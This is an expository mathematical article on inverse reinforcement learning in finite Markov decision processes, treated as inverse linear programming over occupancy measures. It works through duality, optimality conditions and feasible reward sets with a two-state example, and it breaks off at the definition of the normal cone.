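# Inverse reinforcement learning in finite Markov decision processes as inverse linear programming over occupancy measures

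## Markov decision processes, occupancy measures and the planning linear program

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of finding a reward under which an expert's observed behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward and looks for behaviour that maximises it. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) traces the idea of IRL to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell worked it out for finite models in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to use it to learn skills by watching an expert and to find out what a natural system is optimising. They also found that many rewards fit the same behaviour, a difficulty the field has worked on ever since. In the extreme case, a constant reward makes every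 behaviour optimal, so it fits any expert without explaining the expert's choices.

Planning in a finite Markov decision process is a linear program, meaning that it maximises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. IRL is then an inverse linear program, which searches for objectives that make a given feasible point optimal. This gives an exact account of which rewards fit the observed behaviour. We start with the forward problem, planning, because the inverse problem depends on it.

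### The model

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent acting step by step in an uncertain environment. At each time t = 0, 1, 2, …, the environment is in one of finitely many states s. The agent picks one of finitely many actions a and receives a reward r(s,a), and the environment moves to the next state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The model also includes an initial distribution μ0, where μ0(s) is the probability of starting in s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward received at time t has weight γ^t.

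A policy π is a rule for acting, with π(a|s) the probability of choosing action a in state s. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state. The discounted return of a policy is the expected total

J(π) = E[ r(s_0,a_0) + γ r(s_1,a_1) + γ² r(s_2,a_2) + … ],

and planning means finding a policy that makes J as large as possible. One can read the discount as impatience. Post and Ye (2012), in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes*, offer another reading that is more useful here: after every step the process ends with probability 1−γ, and rewards that would have come later never arrive.

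An MDP with two states, A and B, illustrates nearly everything that follows. The action "stay" keeps the process in its current state, and "switch" moves it to the other state, both with certainty. The discount factor is 1/2, and the process starts in A or B with probability 1/2 each. Vectors over state-action pairs are in the order (A stay, A switch, B stay, B switch). The expert switches in A and stays in B.

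### From policies to occupancy measures

Policies are awkward variables for optimisation. Change the probability of one action in one state and the frequencies of all later states move too, so the return is a nonlinear function of the numbers π(a|s). Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, get rid of the nonlinearity with a standard change of variables. In place of the policy they work with its occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state-action pair. In normalised form the definition is

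d(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a),

where the sum runs over all times t ≥ 0. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), the factor in front makes the entries of d add up to 1. Not everyone includes it. Liu and Li (2026), in *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, leave it out, and so do Wu and colleagues, whose occupancy measures therefore add up to 1/(1−γ). Nothing of substance hangs on this, but a formula carried from one paper to another can easily end up wrong by exactly that factor.

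With the factor included, d is a probability distribution. If the process ends with probability 1−γ after each step, d(s,a) is the probability that the last step took action a in state s. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) describes this as averaging out the time variable with a geometric distribution.

In the two-state example, half of all runs start in A, where the expert switches immediately and never returns. "A switch" therefore has weight only at time 0, and that weight is (1−γ) × 1/2 = 1/4. The expert always stays in B, so "B stay" has the remaining weight of 3/4. The expert's occupancy measure is d_E = (0, 1/4, 3/4, 0).

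The return is linear in d. Write the expected reward at time t as the sum over pairs of r(s,a) Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a), multiply by γ^t, add up over t and swap the order of the two sums, which is legitimate because the discounted series converges absolutely. What multiplies each r(s,a) is d(s,a)/(1−γ), so

(1−γ) J(π) = Σ r(s,a) d(s,a) = r·d.

*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) starts from the same identity. Because 1−γ is a positive constant, ranking policies by r·d gives the same order as ranking them by J.

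### The flow constraints

Not every probability distribution over state-action pairs is an occupancy measure; for example, an agent cannot spend time in a state it cannot reach. The exact restriction comes from counting visits to each state by how they arise.

Take a state s and add up d(s,a) over actions. The total is the discounted frequency of visits to s. Visits at time 0 contribute (1−γ)μ0(s). A visit at any later time t must come from some pair (s',a') at time t−1, followed by a transition into s, so its probability is the sum of P(s|s',a') Pr(s_{t−1} = s', a_{t−1} = a') over all such pairs. Weight by (1−γ)γ^t and sum over t ≥ 1. One factor of γ comes out in front, and what remains inside is d(s',a'). Hence, for every state s,

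Σ_a d(s,a) = (1−γ) μ0(s) + γ Σ_{s',a'} P(s|s',a') d(s',a').

These are the flow constraints. The left side is the total discounted traffic through s, and the right side is the traffic that enters s from the initial distribution and from transitions out of visited states. Post and Ye describe a fluid version in which mass starts on the states, a fraction 1−γ of it disappears at every step, and the rest moves according to the policy. They record the total mass that passes through each action.

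A matrix makes the notation shorter. Let M have one row for each state and one column for each state-action pair. The column for (s,a) has a 1 in row s, from which one subtracts γP(s'|s,a) in every row s'. The flow constraints are then M d = (1−γ)μ0. In the two-state example there are two of them:

- State A: (1/2) d(A,stay) + d(A,switch) − (1/2) d(B,switch) = 1/4
- State B: −(1/2) d(A,switch) + (1/2) d(B,stay) + d(B,switch) = 1/4

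The coefficient on "A stay" is 1 − γ = 1/2 because staying uses one visit to A and returns half a visit to it. Substituting d_E gives 1/4 in the first equation and −1/8 + 3/8 = 1/4 in the second. Adding the two equations shows that the four entries sum to 1, so this doesn't need a separate constraint.

So every policy has an occupancy measure that satisfies the flow constraints. The converse is also true, and without it the linear program would be useless. Take any nonnegative d that satisfies them and read a policy from it by dividing each entry by its state's total:

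π(a|s) = d(s,a) / Σ_{a'} d(s,a').

The occupancy measure of this policy π is d. Substituting π into the flow constraints gives n equations in the n state totals alone. These equations have only one solution, because the difference between any two solutions would have to equal γ times itself after one step of π's transitions. Such a step cannot increase the sum of absolute values, and γ is below 1, so the difference is zero. The true state totals of π solve the same equations, so they equal those of d, and the individual entries then agree as well.

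It follows that the set of all occupancy measures is exactly

Φ = { d ≥ 0, M d = (1−γ)μ0 },

the occupancy polytope. (A polytope is a bounded region with flat sides, the general version of a polygon.) The course notes *Linear programming formulation* state the first half of this more generally: even a policy that randomises and consults the whole history of play has an occupancy measure in Φ. Dividing by state totals then gives a policy without memory that has the same occupancy measure and hence, for every reward, the same return. Remembering the past gains an agent nothing in this setting.

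The change of variables alters what it means to mix two policies. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin once, before starting, to choose between following the expert and following the expert's opposite, which stays in A and switches in B. Its occupancy measure is the average of (0, 1/4, 3/4, 0) and (3/4, 0, 0, 1/4), which is (3/8, 1/8, 3/8, 1/8). Dividing by state totals gives a policy that stays with probability 3/4 in either state. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities instead gives a policy that stays with probability 1/2 and has occupancy measure (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). Only the average of the occupancy measures lies on the straight line in Φ between the two original policies, and returns are linear along that line.

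### The planning linear program

Planning in an MDP is now the problem

maximise r·d subject to M d = (1−γ)μ0 and d ≥ 0.

The reward appears only in the objective, and the dynamics, discount and starting distribution appear only in the constraints. In IRL, where the reward is the unknown, the feasible region is therefore fully known and is the same for every candidate reward.

Linear programming over occupancy measures is about as old as the study of MDPs. Manne (1959), in *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*, took as unknowns the joint probabilities x_ij of finding the system in state i and making decision j. These are occupancy measures, though Manne did not use the term. The paper appeared in *Management Science* in 1960 as *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions*, with an example from inventory control. Manne thought linear programming might prove an efficient alternative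 to Richard Bellman's functional equations, and found the closeness of the two fields interesting whatever its computational value. Manne's criterion was average cost per unit of time, while d'Epenoux (1963), in *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem*, combined dynamic and linear programming for the discounted case, which is the relevant one here. Most authors now cite Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook *Markov Decision Processes*, whose section 6.9 treats the discounted linear program. Liu and Li cite it for their version, and the course notes take their list of results from it.

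### The shape of the polytope

In the two-state example, Φ can be drawn in the plane because its four variables satisfy two independent equations, leaving two degrees of freedom. Let x = d(A,switch) and y = d(B,switch). The flow equations give the other two entries as d(A,stay) = 1/2 − 2x + y and d(B,stay) = 1/2 + x − 2y. All four entries must be nonnegative, so Φ is a quadrilateral, and its corners are the occupancy measures of the four deterministic policies.

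| Policy | Occupancy measure | (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A, stay in B | (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Switch in A, stay in B (the expert) | (0, 1/4, 3/4, 0) | (1/4, 0) |
| Stay in A, switch in B | (3/4, 0, 0, 1/4) | (0, 1/4) |
| Switch in A, switch in B | (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |

Plotted with x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical, the occupancy measures form a kite that is symmetric about the line y = x. It has a right angle at the origin, an obtuse angle a short way along each axis, and an acute angle at (1/2, 1/2). Along each side, the action in one state is fixed while the behaviour in the other changes. On the bottom side, for instance, the policy always stays when in state B, and its behaviour in state A ranges from always staying at the left end to always switching at the right end, where the expert lies. Points inside the kite correspond to policies that randomise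 in both states.

In every finite MDP, as in the example, the corners, or vertices, of the set of occupancy measures correspond to deterministic policies. Wu and colleagues prove this in two steps. The first shows that the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy is always a vertex. Suppose it were a mixture of two other occupancy measures. Its entry is zero for any action the policy never takes in a given state, and a mixture of nonnegative numbers is zero only if both numbers are, so the other two policies never take that action there either. Both must then act like the deterministic policy in every state it visits, which makes their occupancy measures equal to the original and contradicts the assumption. The second step shows that every vertex is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. Every vertex of a polytope is the sole maximiser of some linear objective, which here is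 a reward. Every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, because if an optimal policy randomises between two actions in a state, the state's value is an average of the two actions' values, and putting all the probability on the better one loses nothing. The vertex must therefore be the occupancy measure of that deterministic policy.

Post and Ye show by counting that a vertex has exactly one action with positive occupancy in each state, assuming every state has some starting mass. With n states there are n flow equations, so a vertex has at most n positive entries. Every state has positive occupancy, so each needs at least one positive entry.

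An MDP with 20 states and 4 actions per state has 4^20 deterministic policies, about a trillion, but its linear program has only 80 variables and 20 equations. The simplex method, the classical algorithm for linear programs, moves from vertex to vertex by changing the action in one state at a time. Post and Ye proved that when all transitions are deterministic and the method always makes the switch with the largest gain, the number of steps grows at most polynomially in the numbers of states and actions, regardless of the discount factor.

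Their assumption about starting mass matters because an occupancy measure does not determine the policy at states that the policy never visits. The total for such a state is zero, so we cannot divide by it. Wu and colleagues state that a policy produces a given d if and only if it follows the division rule wherever the state's total is positive. Elsewhere, it can choose actions in any way. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour choose all actions with equal probability in unvisited states and note that this choice is arbitrary.

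If the two-state process always started in B, an agent that stays in B would never visit A, so "stay in A, stay in B" and "switch in A, stay in B" would have the same occupancy measure, (0, 0, 1, 0). The other two deterministic policies would give (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/3, 0, 2/3). The four policies would therefore produce only three vertices, and the kite would become a triangle. If an expert stayed in B, we could not determine what it would do in A even from a perfectly measured occupancy. The running example starts in each state with probability 1/2 to avoid this problem.

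### Duality and the advantage

Every linear program has a partner, its dual, which bounds the best value from the other side. The dual of the planning program has one variable v(s) for each state:

minimise (1−γ) μ0·v subject to M^T v ≥ r.

The constraint for the pair (s,a) is v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s'). The number v assigns to each state must therefore be at least the reward for any action there plus the expected discounted value of the next state. The dual minimizes the average of v over the starting distribution, subject to these constraints. Some papers, including *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), call the value program the primal and the occupancy program the dual, which doesn't change the mathematics.

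Weak duality is the statement that any v satisfying the constraints gives an upper bound on the return of every policy. The proof is a single chain. For d in Φ and v with M^T v ≥ r,

r·d ≤ (M^T v)·d = v·(M d) = (1−γ) μ0·v.

The inequality holds because the entries of d are nonnegative, and the last step uses the flow constraints. We can therefore check whether a policy is optimal by looking for a v whose bound equals the policy's return, without examining the other policies.

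By strong duality, such a v always exists for an optimal policy, so the two programs have the same optimal value. In an MDP, this v is the optimal value function v*, where v*(s) is the largest expected discounted return attainable from s. By Bellman's optimality equation, v*(s) equals the maximum over actions of r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v*(s'), so v* satisfies every dual constraint, and in each state at least one constraint holds with equality. A policy that takes only actions whose constraints hold with equality attains the bound. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) interprets the dual variables as shadow values, the economic term for what one more unit of a resource, here starting mass in a state, would be worth.

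Suppose the agent in the two-state example earns 1 whenever it stays in B and nothing otherwise, so that r = (0, 0, 1, 0). Staying in B forever is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. From A, the best plan is to switch to B and stay there, which is worth half as much because the rewards begin one step later. So v* = (1, 2), and the dual value is 1/2 × (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2) = 3/4. The expert's return, r·d_E, is also 3/4, so the expert is optimal for this reward.

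How far any other policy falls short depends on the slack in the dual constraints. The standard quantity is the advantage of an action, its one-step gain or loss relative to v:

advantage(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s') − v(s).

It is the constraint's slack with the sign reversed, and in linear programming it goes by the name of reduced cost. Post and Ye call it the gain: how much better off the agent would be in s if it took action a once and went back to its usual policy afterwards. Subtracting the two ends of the weak-duality chain gives an exact formula for the distance between them:

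(1−γ) μ0·v − r·d = −Σ d(s,a) × advantage(s,a).

If v satisfies the dual constraints, no advantage is positive, so the right-hand side is a sum of nonnegative terms and is zero only if every term is zero. Therefore, d and v are both optimal exactly when each pair (s,a) has d(s,a) = 0 or advantage zero, a condition called complementary slackness. An optimal agent uses only actions that are as good as the best available. It may still leave an action with advantage zero unused, because a tie gives it no reason to take both actions.

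With v* = (1, 2), the advantages in the example are −1/2 for "A stay", 0 for "A switch", 0 for "B stay" and −3/2 for "B switch". The expert uses only the two state-action pairs with zero advantage. The policy that always stays puts half of its occupancy on "A stay", so its return is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 lower than the expert's. This agrees with their returns, which are 1/2 for the policy that always stays and 3/4 for the expert.

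The simplex method finds the same answer. It can start from the policy that always stays, whose values are 0 in A and 2 in B. Relative to those values, switching in A has a gain of 0 + 1/2 × 2 − 0 = 1, and switching in B has a gain of −2. The method therefore changes the action in A, which moves it along the bottom side of the kite to the expert's corner. It stops there because no gain is positive.

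The starting distribution changes every occupancy measure in Φ, but the course notes point out that it does not affect which policy is optimal as long as each state has positive starting probability. Under that condition, the value vector v* is the only solution of the dual, because raising any entry of v above v* would raise the objective. If a state has zero starting probability and the optimal policy never reaches it, v can often be raised there without raising the objective, so the dual has many solutions.

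## From optimality conditions to an inverse linear program

Complementary slackness links a reward r, an occupancy measure and a value vector v. In planning, the reward is known and we solve for the other two, whereas in IRL the occupancy measure is known and we solve for r and v. The IRL problem is no harder than planning, because the optimality conditions are jointly linear in r and v when the occupancy measure is fixed.

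Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, credit Burton and Toint's 1990s papers with drawing optimisation researchers to inverse problems of this kind. Burton and Toint were interested in earthquakes. If seismic waves take the fastest routes through the ground, their arrival times give information about how long each patch of ground takes to cross. IRL has the same structure, with a policy in place of a route and rewards in place of crossing times.

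### Ahuja and Orlin's conditions

Ahuja and Orlin start from a linear program that minimises a cost:

minimise Σ_j c_j x_j subject to Σ_j a_ij x_j ≥ b_i for every i, and l_j ≤ x_j ≤ u_j for every j.

They take a feasible point x⁰, which need not be optimal for the current costs, and call a cost vector inverse feasible if x⁰ is optimal under it. To find all such cost vectors, they write down the dual program and the complementary slackness conditions and then substitute x⁰. The dual has a variable y_i ≥ 0 for each constraint, λ_j ≥ 0 for each lower bound and φ_j ≥ 0 for each upper bound. (Their own letters are π for y and d for the new cost vector, which would clash with policies and occupancy measures.)

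Complementary slackness makes y_i zero wherever constraint i has room to spare at x⁰. Only the binding constraints remain, the ones that hold with equality. Let B be the set of these. The result is one equation per variable:

- If x⁰_j is at its lower bound, c_j = Σ_{i in B} a_ij y_i + λ_j.
- If x⁰_j is at its upper bound, c_j = Σ_{i in B} a_ij y_i − φ_j.
- If x⁰_j is strictly between its bounds, c_j = Σ_{i in B} a_ij y_i.

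A cost vector is inverse feasible exactly when some nonnegative y, λ and φ satisfy these equations.

Each y_i can be read as the shadow price of constraint i, so Σ a_ij y_i is the value of what one unit of x_j contributes towards the constraints. If x_j is strictly between its bounds, its unit cost must equal this value, since otherwise moving x_j up or down would lower the cost net of the value contributed. If x_j is at its lower bound, its unit cost may exceed the value, and λ_j is the excess. If x_j is at its upper bound, its unit cost may be less than the value, and φ_j is the shortfall.

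The optimality conditions depend on x⁰ only through which constraints bind and which variables are at a bound. Once these are known, every condition is linear in the unknown costs and prices. Ahuja and Orlin then seek the inverse-feasible cost vector nearest to a given one, but the conditions do not depend on that objective.

### The same conditions in an MDP

Planning maximises reward, so the costs are c = −r. The variables are the occupancies d(s,a), which have lower bounds of zero. They need no upper bounds because the flow constraints already keep each d(s,a) at or below 1.

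The flow constraints are equations, which always bind, so every state keeps its dual variable. This variable can be positive or negative because an equation is equivalent to two opposite inequalities, and its dual variable is the difference between their nonnegative multipliers.

| Ahuja and Orlin's program | Planning in an MDP |
|---|---|
| Variable x_j | Occupancy d(s,a) |
| Cost c_j | −r(s,a) |
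| Constraint i | Flow constraint of state s |
| Price y_i | −v(s) |
| Variable at its lower bound | Pair with d_E(s,a) = 0 |
| Variable at its upper bound | None |
| Variable strictly between its bounds | Pair with d_E(s,a) > 0 |
| Excess cost λ_j | −advantage(s,a) |

For a pair that the expert uses, the third equation becomes −r(s,a) = (M^T y)(s,a). For an unused pair, the first becomes −r(s,a) = (M^T y)(s,a) + λ(s,a). Multiplying both by −1 and writing v for −y gives

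- r(s,a) = (M^T v)(s,a) wherever d_E(s,a) > 0,
- r(s,a) = (M^T v)(s,a) − λ(s,a), with λ(s,a) ≥ 0, wherever d_E(s,a) = 0.

The inequality reverses because the MDP maximizes reward instead of minimizing cost. The reward of an unused action is too low by the shortfall λ(s,a), just as the cost of an unused variable is too high in a minimization problem.

These conditions always have a solution. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, mention a simple one, a reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others. It corresponds to v = 0 and λ = 1 on every unused pair. This reward only restates what the expert did, so satisfying the conditions requires no information beyond the expert's actions.

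### Two equivalent tests

Eliminating λ from the optimality conditions gives a test for whether a reward r makes the expert optimal. We call this test the support form, after the support of d_E, which is the set of state-action pairs where d_E is positive.

**Support form.** There is a v with M^T v ≥ r, and with (M^T v)(s,a) = r(s,a) wherever d_E(s,a) > 0.

The second test replaces the separate equalities with a single one, which says that the dual bound equals the expert's return.

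**Gap form.** There is a v with M^T v ≥ r and (1−γ)μ0·v = r·d_E.

For any d_E in Φ, the two tests accept the same rewards, with the same v. This follows from the duality formula for the distance between a policy's return and the bound, applied to the expert:

(1−γ)μ0·v − r·d_E = Σ d_E(s,a) × [(M^T v)(s,a) − r(s,a)].

If M^T v ≥ r, every term of the sum is nonnegative, so the duality gap is zero if and only if equality holds on the support of the expert's occupancy measure. When equality holds, the expert is optimal by weak duality. Conversely, strong duality guarantees that such a v exists for every reward under which the expert is optimal.

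The formula requires that d_E satisfy the flow constraints exactly. An occupancy measure estimated from a finite sample usually does not satisfy them, so the two tests can give different results.

Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021) make the same substitution for general linear programs in their survey, also titled *Inverse Optimization*. They regard the two versions as interchangeable when the observed decision must be exactly optimal, but warn that the versions lead to different loss functions when it need not be. Kim and colleagues use the gap form and admit only rewards with nonnegative entries that sum to 1. This fixes the scale of the reward, so shortfalls in return are comparable across candidate rewards.

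According to the survey, the earliest work on inverse optimisation compared the observed solution with every other feasible solution instead of using either test. This is practical only when there are few feasible solutions. For an MDP it would be enough to compare the expert with every deterministic policy, but the number of these policies grows exponentially with the number of states. The support form has only one condition for each state-action pair, but it adds one unknown for each state.

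Checking a known reward r is even easier, since it only requires planning once under r to compute v* and checking that the expert uses only actions with zero advantage. When r is unknown, v is unknown too, and a linear programming solver finds them together.

The inverse problem is a linear program only if the transition probabilities P are known. The optimality conditions contain the product P(s'|s,a) v(s'), which is nonlinear if P must be estimated along with v. Chan and colleagues describe the same difficulty in general linear programs, where estimating the constraint matrix along with the dual variables produces products of unknowns.

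### The two inequalities of the running example

In the two-state MDP, with the expert that switches in A and stays in B, the support form consists of two equations and two inequalities:

- A stay: (1/2) v(A) ≥ r(A stay)
- A switch: v(A) − (1/2) v(B) = r(A switch)
- B stay: (1/2) v(B) = r(B stay)
- B switch: v(B) − (1/2) v(A) ≥ r(B switch)

The equations determine v. The third line gives v(B) = 2 r(B stay), and the second then gives v(A) = r(A switch) + r(B stay). Substituting both into the remaining lines eliminates v:

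r(A stay) ≤ [r(A switch) + r(B stay)]/2

r(B switch) ≤ 1.5 r(B stay) − 0.5 r(A switch)

A reward makes the expert optimal if and only if it satisfies these two inequalities. The gap form gives the same condition. Its equation is (1/4)[v(A) + v(B)] = (1/4) r(A switch) + (3/4) r(B stay). The constraints for the two state-action pairs the expert uses imply that the left side is at least as large as the right, so the equation can hold only if both constraints are tight.

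Doubling the first inequality gives 2 r(A stay) ≤ r(A switch) + r(B stay). The left side is the value of staying in A forever, and the right side is the value of switching to B and remaining there. Under the second inequality, an agent in B gains nothing by switching to A for r(B switch), switching back for r(A switch), and then staying in B, compared with staying in B all along.

The round trip explains why r(A switch) has a negative sign in the second inequality even though the expert takes that action. Suppose r = (0, 4, 1, 0), so that switching out of A earns a reward of 4 and staying in B earns 1. The second inequality then becomes 0 ≤ 1.5 − 2, which is false. Under this reward, an agent does better to keep going back to A so that it can leave again. Switching in both states gives a return of 1/2 × 4 = 2, while the expert's return is 1/4 × 4 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.75. Raising the reward of an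 action that the expert takes can therefore make the expert suboptimal.

The reward (0, 0, 1, 0) from the planning example satisfies both inequalities strictly, since they reduce to 0 ≤ 1/2 and 0 ≤ 1.5. A constant reward satisfies both with equality because it makes every policy optimal.

### Ng and Russell's condition

The elimination of v works in the same way for any deterministic policy π. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under π, and P_a the matrix for taking action a everywhere. Write r_π for the vector of rewards r(s,π(s)), and r_a for the vector of rewards r(s,a). If the expert visits every state, the equalities of the support form read v = r_π + γ P_π v, and therefore

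v = (I − γP_π)^(-1) r_π,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is below 1. This v is the expert's own value function, its expected discounted return from each state. The remaining constraints say that no other action does better in a single step, so r_a + γP_a v ≤ r_π + γP_π v. Substituting for v gives, for every action a,

r_π − r_a + γ (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1) r_π ≥ 0.

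Now suppose that the reward depends only on the state, with R(s) in place of r(s,a). Then r_π and r_a are both equal to R and cancel. Dividing by γ, which must be positive here, leaves

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* uses this condition to characterise the rewards that make a policy optimal. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Dong and Wang, 2024) restates it as the basis of IRL. Ng and Russell derived it from Bellman's optimality conditions, but eliminating v from the support form gives the same condition.

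In the running example, (I − γP_π)^(-1) R = (R(A) + R(B), 2R(B)). In either state, the expert's action leads to B and the alternative leads to A, so both rows of the condition reduce to R(B) ≥ R(A). Setting the rewards for staying and switching equal in each state in the two inequalities above gives the same result. If rewards depend only on the state, we can infer from the expert's policy only that B is at least as good as A.

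State rewards can explain less behaviour than state-action rewards can. Suppose an agent always switches between states A and B. Switching is optimal in A only if B is at least as valuable as A, and it is optimal in B only if A is at least as valuable as B. The two values must therefore be equal, which forces R(A) = R(B), so only a constant reward fits. A state-action reward could instead assign 1 to each switch.

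In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) sort finite problems with state rewards into three regimes. In the first, no reward other than zero makes the given policy optimal. No problem falls into this regime, because the rows of P_π and P_a all sum to 1, so a constant R makes the left side of the condition zero for any policy. At worst, constant rewards are the only solutions, as they are for the agent that always switches.

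Dong and Wang also connect the condition to inverse linear programming. They remark that finding the smallest change to a cost vector under the L1 or L-infinity norm is a linear program, and that this coincides with Ng and Russell's formulation. This overstates the match. Both problems use linear constraints to require that an observed solution be optimal, but they choose a single answer by different criteria. Dong (2026) makes a more defensible claim in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, which lists Ng and Russell's work as an explicit case of inverse optimisation.

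Keeping v can make computation easier. The matrix condition has fewer unknowns, but it contains an inverse, which can be dense even when the transitions are sparse. In the support form, each constraint involves one reward, the value of the current state and the values of the states that can follow.

### The inverse MDP and the feasible reward set

Chan and colleagues include an inverse MDP in their survey and attribute the approach to 2010 work by Erkin and colleagues. They write planning as the value program, the dual of the occupancy program, with the unweighted sum of v(s) over states as its objective. They then require the constraint for the observed action in each state to hold with equality. This is the support form for an expert that visits every state and uses one action in each. Up to a constant factor, the unweighted sum is equivalent to starting in every state with equal probability.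 Their displayed set of rewards omits the discount factor, but the optimisation problem just below it includes the factor in the right place.

In the value program, the reward is on the right-hand side of the constraints, so IRL looks like recovering unknown constraints from a dual solution. In the occupancy program, the reward is the objective, so Ahuja and Orlin's conditions apply unchanged. Chan and colleagues observe that IRL and inverse optimisation have developed in parallel with little exchange.

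The IRL literature arrived at the same set by another route. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, proposed to study the whole feasible reward set, meaning all rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal, before choosing any member of it. They describe the set in two ways. The implicit description, which they credit to Ng and Russell, is that the advantage relative to the expert's value function is zero for actions the expert takes and at most zero for all others. The explicit description says that r is feasible if and only if

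r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') − ζ(s,a) × [1 if π_E(a|s) = 0, and 0 otherwise]

for some vector V and some nonnegative ζ. The first two terms are (M^T V)(s,a), and ζ is the shortfall λ. Apart from the treatment of unvisited states, this is Ahuja and Orlin's characterisation line for line. Metelli and colleagues read M^T V as potential shaping. They also point out that the shaping term depends on the MDP and not on the expert, while the penalty term depends on the expert's policy and not on the MDP.

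The explicit description lets us construct a feasible reward by choosing any V, computing M^T V, and subtracting any nonnegative amounts from the entries for actions that the expert doesn't take. In the running example, V = (1, 2) gives M^T V = (1/2, 0, 1, 3/2). Subtracting 1/2 from "A stay" and 3/2 from "B switch" gives the familiar reward (0, 0, 1, 0).

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with a fixed number of steps instead of a discount. Rewards, values and policies may then vary by stage, and the next-stage value replaces the discounted one. They take their explicit formula from *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which has a plus sign before the next-stage value. The minus sign in the 2023 version is correct, because the current value must equal the reward plus the next value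 for any action the expert takes. They also stress that only the set of actions the expert takes matters, not how often each is taken. The support form shows this, since it depends on d_E only through which entries of d_E are positive.

### States the expert never visits

These conditions from the IRL literature and the survey start from a policy and require its action to be optimal in every state. The support and gap forms start from an occupancy measure and require only that the expert's return from the starting distribution be as high as possible. If the expert visits every state, both approaches accept the same rewards. Otherwise the accepted rewards can differ, because only the policy-based conditions require optimal actions at unvisited states.

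Suppose that the running MDP always starts in B and that the expert stays there, so d_E = (0, 0, 1, 0). Only one pair has positive occupancy, and the support form has a single equation, v(B) = 2 r(B stay). The other three constraints become bounds on v(A):

- v(A) ≥ 2 r(A stay)
- v(A) ≥ r(A switch) + r(B stay)
- v(A) ≤ 4 r(B stay) − 2 r(B switch)

A suitable v(A) exists exactly when neither lower bound exceeds the upper bound, which gives

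r(B switch) ≤ 2 r(B stay) − r(A stay)

r(B switch) ≤ 1.5 r(B stay) − 0.5 r(A switch)

The first inequality means that moving to A and remaining there is no better than staying in B. The second means that moving to A and coming straight back is no better either. Neither compares the two actions in A, so the unvisited state A constrains the reward only through how good it would be to go there.

A policy-based test would require the expert's action in A. If that action is "switch", the test requires r(A stay) ≤ [r(A switch) + r(B stay)]/2, as in the original example. The reward (1, 0, 1, 0), which pays 1 for staying in either state, violates this condition because under it an agent in A should stay. It still passes the occupancy-based test, with any v(A) between 2 and 4, because an agent that starts in B and stays there earns the highest possible reward at every step. The reward (3, 0, 1, 0)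 fails both tests because an agent in B would earn more by switching to A and staying there.

The matrix formula for v obscures this difference because it uses the expert's own values. If the expert would switch in A, these values are v(A) = 1 and v(B) = 2 under the reward (1, 0, 1, 0). They violate v(A) ≥ 2, so the matrix condition rejects the reward, even though other choices of v(A) certify that the expert is optimal from B. The formula is therefore safe only if the expert visits every state or if the aim is to make its policy optimal everywhere.

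Lazzati and colleagues define both sets of rewards for problems with a fixed number of steps and a deterministic expert. The older, policy-based set lies inside the newer, return-based one, and the two coincide when the expert reaches every state at every stage. Lazzati and colleagues also prove that a reward belongs to the return-based set exactly when the expert's action is best in every visited state under every policy that copies the expert in those states, whatever the policy does elsewhere. One such policy acts optimally in the unvisited states, so the expert's action must yield at least as high a return as the best detour through them.

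They argue for the larger set because recorded trajectories contain no information about the expert's choices in states it never reaches, so nobody can estimate the smaller set from them. They also argue that the missing choices do not matter, because an agent that optimises a reward from the larger set can match the expert without entering those states. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) also adopts the less restrictive definition.

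The second part of that argument holds only while the starting distribution and the dynamics stay the same. An agent that optimises (1, 0, 1, 0) and starts in A will stay there, whereas the expert would leave. If the analyst has the expert's complete policy, such as a written protocol that prescribes an action for every state, the policy-based test can rule out this reward, but the occupancy-based test cannot.

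## The set of rewards that explain an expert

The support form tests one reward at a time, and the rewards that pass form a cone. The shape of this cone determines how much an analyst can learn about a reward from optimal behaviour alone.

### The normal cone

A reward and an occupancy measure both have one entry per state-action pair, so we can treat them as vectors in the same space. The normal cone to Φ at d_E is the set

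N(d_E) = { r : r·(d − d_E) ≤ 0 for every d in Φ }.

A reward in the normal cone makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the direction from d_E to any other point of Φ.

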